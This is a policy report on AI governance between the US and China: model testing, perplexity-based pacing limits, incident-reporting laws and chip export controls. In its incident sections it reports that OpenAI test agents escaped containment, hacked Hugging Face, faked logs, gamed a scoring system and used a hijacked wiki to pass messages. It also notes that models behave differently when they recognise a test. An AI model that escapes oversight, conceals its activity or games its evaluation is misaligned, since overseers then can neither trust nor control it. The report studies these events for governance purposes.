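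Britain and the United States can test many Chinese models without asking, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China has less access to American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and do not offer those models in China.

China has researchers who could exchange methods with foreign institutes. Several universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to those institutes. A Chinese standards committee issued an AI safety framework in 2024 and revised it a year later. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI went further with a framework that sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory has tested both American and Chinese models against these lines. American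 and Chinese scientists therefore work on similar problems, even though their institutes do not share a network.

### Where both countries take part

American and Chinese experts write AI standards together in SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The committee has an American secretariat and held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018, under a chair who worked for Huawei. Each national standards body has one vote, as each state does in the ITU. But a standard normally needs the support of two thirds of the participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, and nobody has to adopt it. Only a few dozen countries participate fully, so many poorer ones have no vote.

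The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI responsibly, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Companies in both countries have paid auditors to certify that they follow it. The certificate covers a company's procedures and does not show whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

The International AI Safety Report covers that kind of danger by summarising published research. It involves no new testing and recommends no policies. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the independent experts who write it. China backed both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Russia has backed neither. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, but American researchers still contributed, so the government's withdrawal did little to reduce the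 evidence available to everyone else.

### Do testing standards spread on their own?

An optimist could point to the internet's voluntary standards, which spread without a treaty. Testing methods can spread the same way, since anyone in Beijing can download the network's guide. Governments and businesses that buy AI will want scores they can compare, which will give developers that want to sell to them a reason to use common tests.

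But AI developers have less reason to use a common test than makers of internet equipment have to use common protocols, because the equipment can't work without them. A model works just as well if its developer used an unusual test or none. A test affects a company's sales only if customers or regulators demand it. They are more likely to demand tests of accuracy than of whether a model would help a terrorist, because most of the harm from terrorism would fall on other people.

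Some of the most useful evaluation methods are dangerous to publish. A good test of biological knowledge may contain instructions that a terrorist could use. Developers may also train on published questions, deliberately or not, which inflates scores. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive questions and techniques for defeating safeguards, according to UK AISI. Allies can exchange the withheld material privately, but the United States and China would each be giving it to the country they most fear might misuse it.

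The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned of another problem: models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, two institutes could run the same test, get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Publishing the test may make it easier to recognise. To find out whether a model is behaving differently under test, testers may need access to its internal workings or training, which companies guard much more closely than test scores.

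### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November and December 2026, two competing American companies tried to agree on a measure for slowing AI development. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also included OpenAI's own figures, although they would help competitors judge OpenAI's progress.

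Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a collection of its internal source code (KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026)).

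Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test on OpenAI's private code. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so the first wrongly looks better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts.

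Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Kaplan first objects that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Pachocki had acknowledged this gap. The gap is serious because OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining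 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz notes.

A developer could also make the number worse without making the model weaker. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would be harder to spot, because if one token in 1,000 contained a Z and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, its average loss would rise by only about 0.1. A limit gives companies, which usually want high test scores, a reason to want low ones.

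Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

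Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, since companies could improve a flawed standard over time. But they think the limit would need competent auditors who could read the training methods and data, unless everyone relied on the companies' good faith. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods they could not yet use. A company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly, so the temptation to cheat would grow the longer the limit lasted.

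Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that would slow progress if companies obeyed it, that companies could not escape by relabelling their work, and that experts could apply consistently. A definition based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, does badly on the second condition. But a limit on computing power is difficult too, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment improves safety or capability.

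Within two weeks, the two companies had both published figures that AI developers rarely share. They agreed that a common measure would be useful, but not on what to measure or who would judge compliance. The United States and China would face the same technical questions with far less trust. Even a single-number limit might require a Chinese auditor to read OpenAI's training code and an American auditor to read Moonshot's.

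### Private evaluators as go-betweens

A private evaluator might see more than a rival government could. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the American government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers would volunteer for certification in return for some protection from lawsuits. Ball notes that companies may break competition law if they exchange safety information directly, so they need an intermediary. Ball also thinks such bodies could adapt faster than a regulator, which matters because some legal thresholds failed to cover reasoning models when those appeared.

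American companies have started to allow outside evaluation. Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others accepted external audits under a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

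The work of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, shows both the promise and the limits of sharing evaluations. In October 2026 METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers learned how much of the conclusions they had to take on trust.

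A similar arrangement could let Washington share a conclusion with Beijing without revealing the secrets behind it. But China has little reason to trust a Californian organisation, and the United States would be just as wary of one from Shanghai. Two evaluators, one chosen by each government, could examine the same model and publish a joint conclusion. A third country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, could host them. Either arrangement would need the developer's consent, and the developer's government might forbid it.

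Even a trusted evaluator may struggle to give a clear answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan wants a limit to include these abilities, among others.

Private testing is much easier once a model is on sale. In October 2026 the company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, and put a DeepSeek model second in cybersecurity, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. These results look very different from the July assessment of Kimi K3, but the models and tests also differed. Such rankings are useful because no government commissions them, but they come too late for anyone who wants to know about a dangerous model before its release.

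### After a diplomatic split

Governments would probably keep sharing test methods even after a split on the scale of 2012. A government that left the network could keep using the network's guide, and the others would lose little. SC 42 could also continue, because its members can ignore a standard they dislike. Cooperation on the most sensitive methods would probably stay within alliances, where it is now.

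Published results would also survive, since Britain and the United States did not need China's agreement to test Kimi K3. Governments might even publish more of them as they looked for faults in each other's models. Confidential results are more vulnerable, because a government could stop sharing them overnight without anyone noticing. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing, which covers methods rather than results. Telling a rival what one's own unreleased model can do is a much larger step.

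Access would last only where a developer gives it to everyone. Chinese companies could start keeping the weights of their best models secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Access to unreleased models would be among the first things withdrawn in a crisis, although that is when each side would most want to know what the other has.

A common threshold is the least likely to survive a breakdown in relations, and the United States and China do not have one. Separate thresholds are more realistic. In 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds for when a model's risks would become intolerable. A government or company could keep such a limit after relations broke down because it also protects people at home. Keeping it would be harder if it made the country begin to lose its lead and nobody could tell whether the other side was observing a limit.

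## Can AI incident reporting work across the divide?

A government can warn others about an accident without showing them its models or promising to slow down, so incident reporting requires less of rivals than a common threshold does. But someone has to notice the accident, recognise that it is serious and tell a government that will pass the warning on. European, American and Chinese rules cover companies' reports to regulators, but none requires a government to warn a rival.

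### What companies have to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts one of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, so a Chinese developer may have to report to Brussels just as an American one does. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

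A voluntary code of practice translates "undue delay" into deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Developers send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025)). The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025)).

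Article 73 of the Act separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and widespread infringements (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). But this duty has little to apply to yet, because the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and also gave the AI Office a larger role in receiving incident reports (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

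California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers fewer accidents. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

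- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage) leads to actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

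New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March aligned some of its definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the reporting clause in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they conclude, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

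China's rules cover cybersecurity incidents whether or not AI is involved. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since 1 November 2025, sort incidents into four levels. Operators must report all but the lowest level, including any incident that causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most private companies have four.

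The OECD has tried to give governments a common form for describing AI incidents. Its 2025 reporting framework lists 29 criteria but imposes no duty to report. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that it wants to match the framework wherever possible. China and Russia do not belong to the OECD, but they could still use the framework.

| Rules | In force in December 2026? | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it |
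|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Yes, but the code is voluntary | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not in practice, because the high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
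| California SB 53 | Yes | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
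| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Yes | Network incidents above a set level of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most companies | Cyberspace regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | Incidents, and hazards that could plausibly lead to one | None | Whoever adopts the form |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in San Francisco, copies its own weights to a server in Frankfurt and damages nothing. If the model is on the EU market and its developer has signed the code, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. California requires a report only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Under China's measures, the same escape from a laboratory in Shanghai would probably not count as a reportable incident, because nobody lost money or data. The OECD might call it a "serious AI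 hazard", a term that *AI Act incident notification* contrasts with the EU's focus on harm that has already happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

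OpenAI had signs of trouble before the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to unusual activity by the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of supporting software. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

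The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and also told law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, the two companies compared their findings. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

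In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names several companies that it contacted but no government. A week after publicly disclosing the incident, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also used four accounts on other services during it, and that it was notifying the owners of those services directly. The FBI became involved, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

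California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the clause on deception applied. According to Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. A regulator could have argued that this met part of the definition, but would still have had to show that catastrophic risk was materially higher.

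European law probably did not require a report either. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But OpenAI sells the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it was already on sale in Europe, the exemption is harder to apply to that model's part in the incident.

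As the victim, Hugging Face may have had its own reporting duties. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) advises companies in its position to expect several legal deadlines to run at once. Some European cybersecurity rules apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, and they could have required Hugging Face to notify a European authority if the break-in affected its services or users there. No law required the American government to tell anyone abroad about the break-in.

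Shorter deadlines would have made little difference, because OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection. A duty to report near misses might have done more. If a five-day deadline had started with the alert on 27 June, a report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the break-in began. But staff saw no reason to stop the test, so they might not have reported it either.

First reports can also be wrong about the cause. OpenAI's first statement said that the agents were fixated on finding the solution to their test. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported what two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research had found in six days at OpenAI. The main finding, as summarised there by the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), was that the agents had worked out a way to cheat within four hours,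 then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. At OpenAI's request, the investigators had agreed not to examine its safeguards or how well it handled the incident, so they could not say whether it should have acted sooner.

### A hijacked wiki and other escapes

A second case did produce a report to a foreign authority. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission later said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when.

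Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, so even a 1 per cent chance of that fine has an expected cost of €12 million. That gives developers a strong reason to report when the duty is clear, but a much weaker one after an accident like the wiki, which did no measurable harm and so had no obvious deadline.

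Such escapes have become common. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days of OpenAI's announcement (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*), and Google later confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Agents search for whatever helps them finish a task, so their escapes may cross national borders.

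### Five months after Chernobyl

Governments have set up warning systems across political blocs before. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed that day. It took effect a month later.

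The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That state gives the time, place and nature of the accident and adds details as it learns them. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily.

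Negotiators could work quickly because they left out the hardest subjects, including who pays for the damage and safety standards for reactors, which governments did not agree on until 1994.

The system has kept working during a war. In February 2022 Ukraine told the IAEA that armed forces had seized the Chernobyl site, and kept reporting on its nuclear plants afterward. Japan also kept the agency informed after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but so slowly that the agency's head flew to Tokyo to ask for more information.

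In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and no state reported releasing it. French experts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia's nuclear company denied responsibility. The concentrations in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone even if the material was its own. A reporting threshold based on harm abroad can give a government grounds to stay silent.

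Neighbouring countries can detect radioactive fallout, but an AI accident may leave no trace outside the company's computers. If AI agents break into a computer system, the victim may not know which country they came from.

### Disease outbreaks and the cost of reporting

The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. A government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24. Officials consider whether the outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. They must report it if at least two of the answers are yes.

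This test is broader than the nuclear one or California's, because an outbreak can qualify before it has crossed a border or killed anyone. The WHO may also act on information from doctors, journalists or other unofficial sources. It asks the government concerned to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

The regulations worked fairly well in April 2009, when the United States and Mexico reported a new strain of influenza while it was still spreading. They worked less well for the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, which the WHO learned of on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a local website rather than a formal Chinese notification. The WHO asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January.

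South Africa's experience helps explain why a government might hesitate to report a health threat. In November 2021 its scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days the United States, Britain and the EU restricted travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage restrictions that go further than the health risk requires, but the WHO cannot punish a government that imposes them. Foreign governments could likewise use an AI company's accident report to keep its products out.

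### When the emergency teams fell out

Computer emergency response teams help organisations deal with hacking and other security failures. Hundreds of teams from governments, companies and universities belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which dates from 1990. FIRST gives its members trusted contacts, meetings and common rules for handling confidential information, so a team in one country knows whom to call about an attack coming from another. It does not require members to report anything.

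Technical contacts of this kind can cross political lines. In 2009, ICANN, American companies and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC worked together to block web addresses that the Conficker worm used to receive instructions. OpenAI and Hugging Face similarly identified the source of the July break-in by comparing evidence directly.

But FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. It had already suspended Huawei's team in 2019 because of American export controls. As a private association in the United States, FIRST had to obey American law and could remove members quickly, whereas Russia and Ukraine are both still parties to the nuclear convention. The suspended teams could still contact others individually, but they lost the shared channels while hackers and computer worms continued to cross the same borders.

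### Could rivals agree on a duty to warn?

An AI version of the nuclear convention could be very short. A government would notify another as soon as it learned that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and had entered, or was likely to enter, the other country's computers. The notice would give the time, the systems affected, whether the activity was continuing and a telephone number. It would leave out how the model worked, how it got in and whose fault it was.

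Governments could accept this while still arguing about the UN's role in AI, just as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted early notification without agreeing on reactor safety. Some of the groundwork exists. *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (The Future Society, 2026) describes a dialogue that treated preparing for incidents and setting enforceable red lines as separate subjects. Governments would also have a reason to join, since any that stayed out would not get the warnings.

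Negotiators could still disagree about how to define an incident. China's measures grade incidents partly by how widely illegal content spreads after someone hacks a website. If China wanted that in a common definition, it would reopen the argument about content that divided negotiators in Dubai. A definition limited to unauthorised access to computers would avoid that argument, but it would leave out accidents such as a model helping a terrorist.

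Secrecy is a greater obstacle. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it also revealed that it had an unreleased model capable of carrying one out. Governments will be even more reluctant to reveal what their military systems can do, and would probably exempt those systems from reporting, as they exempted nuclear weapons in 1986. The exemption would cover the accidents that a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack.

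Liability gives companies a reason to delay reporting incidents. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, and the state sued OpenAI in November. HSF Kramer notes that it is unclear how British computer-crime law applies when the attacker is an AI agent, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A treaty could bar governments from using a company's report as evidence in court, though victims could still sue on other evidence.

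Rivalry would make each side suspect the other of hiding accidents, and nobody can fine a government for hiding them. A government's best reason to be honest is that the victim or an outside researcher may find out anyway, as outsiders did with the hijacked wiki. Negotiators could strengthen that reason by copying the WHO's power to ask a government to respond to unofficial reports.

A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn another government. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require them to, and it does not mention foreign governments. New York's officials will be able to pass reports to "other governmental entities", which the law does not limit to American ones. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the people running its side of the new incident channel with China might learn of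 an accident from the news. Chinese officials should hear of a damaging incident within hours, but China's measures do not require them to tell anyone abroad.

The United States would therefore need a federal reporting law before it could reliably keep even a modest promise to warn other countries. If both sides had such laws, a duty to notify could work for accidents that reach another country's computers, because the victim already has some of the evidence. It would be much less effective for an escape that a company stops inside its own laboratory, even if that escape was the best warning of the next one.

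## Can controls on computing power be agreed internationally?

The United States withholds advanced AI chips from China without China's consent. This requires agreement only among the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. A mutual limit would require the United States and China to cap their own use of computing power and let each other check. They have not agreed on any such limit, and withholding chips makes one harder to reach.

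### Why chips are a possible point of control

Anyone can copy an AI model's weights, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. But chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The US, Taiwanese and Dutch governments can therefore block much of the supply.

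Training a frontier model also takes tens of thousands of chips working together. They need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and they draw enough electricity for a grid operator to notice. Small data centres are much easier to hide. China also makes its own AI chips, which no foreign government can count at the border.

### How the American rules work now

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it has changed how strict the controls are. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration never enforced. Since December 2025 the United States has allowed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

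Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company in Shanghai could therefore legally use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if nobody could legally ship it those chips.

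A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials consider applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

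"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it about 15,840 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres that work together over a network count as one.

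Exporters now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to divert them. Shipments to American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Bureau may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

Congress may go further. In early December its leaders were preparing to add three bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports:

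- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote use, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

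Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls the endorsement significant. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

China's Commerce Ministry had warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has the means to do so because it refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which manufacturers of motors, missiles and electronics need. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them. Each country can therefore withhold something the other needs.

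### Have the controls held China back?

Chinese models trail the best American ones only slightly, even though China has far less computing power. This could mean that the controls failed, that Chinese engineers compensated for them, or that China would otherwise be ahead.

Chinese companies have also obtained computing power despite the controls. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The Singapore company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. An Nvidia audit of Megaspeed found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially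 all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Trade records point to smuggling on a larger scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade data and Chinese government records to trace likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

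*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a paper by industry analysts, gives the highest estimate of how many restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. It puts their power draw at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would be roughly a million H100s. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers, though the analysts infer from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 that many contained AI chips. Their total also relies on private data that they sell.

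The estimates differ too much to show how many chips arrived, but large-scale smuggling is no longer in serious doubt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to senators on 3 December.

Leaky controls can still slow a country down. Suppose a Chinese developer's computing power normally doubles every six months. If the new rule and better enforcement took away half of it, that would set the developer back six months. As early signs of an effect, Nanos and colleagues report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans. But they point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

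### The demand for a right of access

In Dubai, African states won a vote on a clause recognising states' right of access to international telecommunications, and the United States and its allies would not accept it. China makes a similar claim about AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which says all countries have equal rights to develop and use the technology and opposes forming exclusive groups to hold others back.

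The countries that supply chips will endorse a right of access to them only in vague terms. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution that favours a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, but it does not entitle anyone to buy chips. The American government still decides who gets Nvidia's best chips, and a right of access would remove that power.

All five countries that the new rule singles out signed the Dubai treaty, and it gives them another reason to want such a right. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose company supplies servers in Malaysia, said the rule risked "vilifying an entire region" even though many customers had passed proper checks (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

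The parallel fails because supplying chips can hurt the supplier. When a telephone network connects another country, its existing customers can call more people. If the United States sells 100,000 chips to China, American developers may get fewer, and a rival may use the exported chips to train a military model. The United States could have accepted the Dubai clause and given up almost nothing, whereas an enforceable right to chips would end its main policy for staying ahead.

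A majority vote would also achieve less than it did in Dubai, because a hundred governments could declare a right to AI chips but do not make the chips themselves.

### How a mutual limit might work

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computation anyone could use to train a model, each would need to know where the other's chips were and how they were being used.

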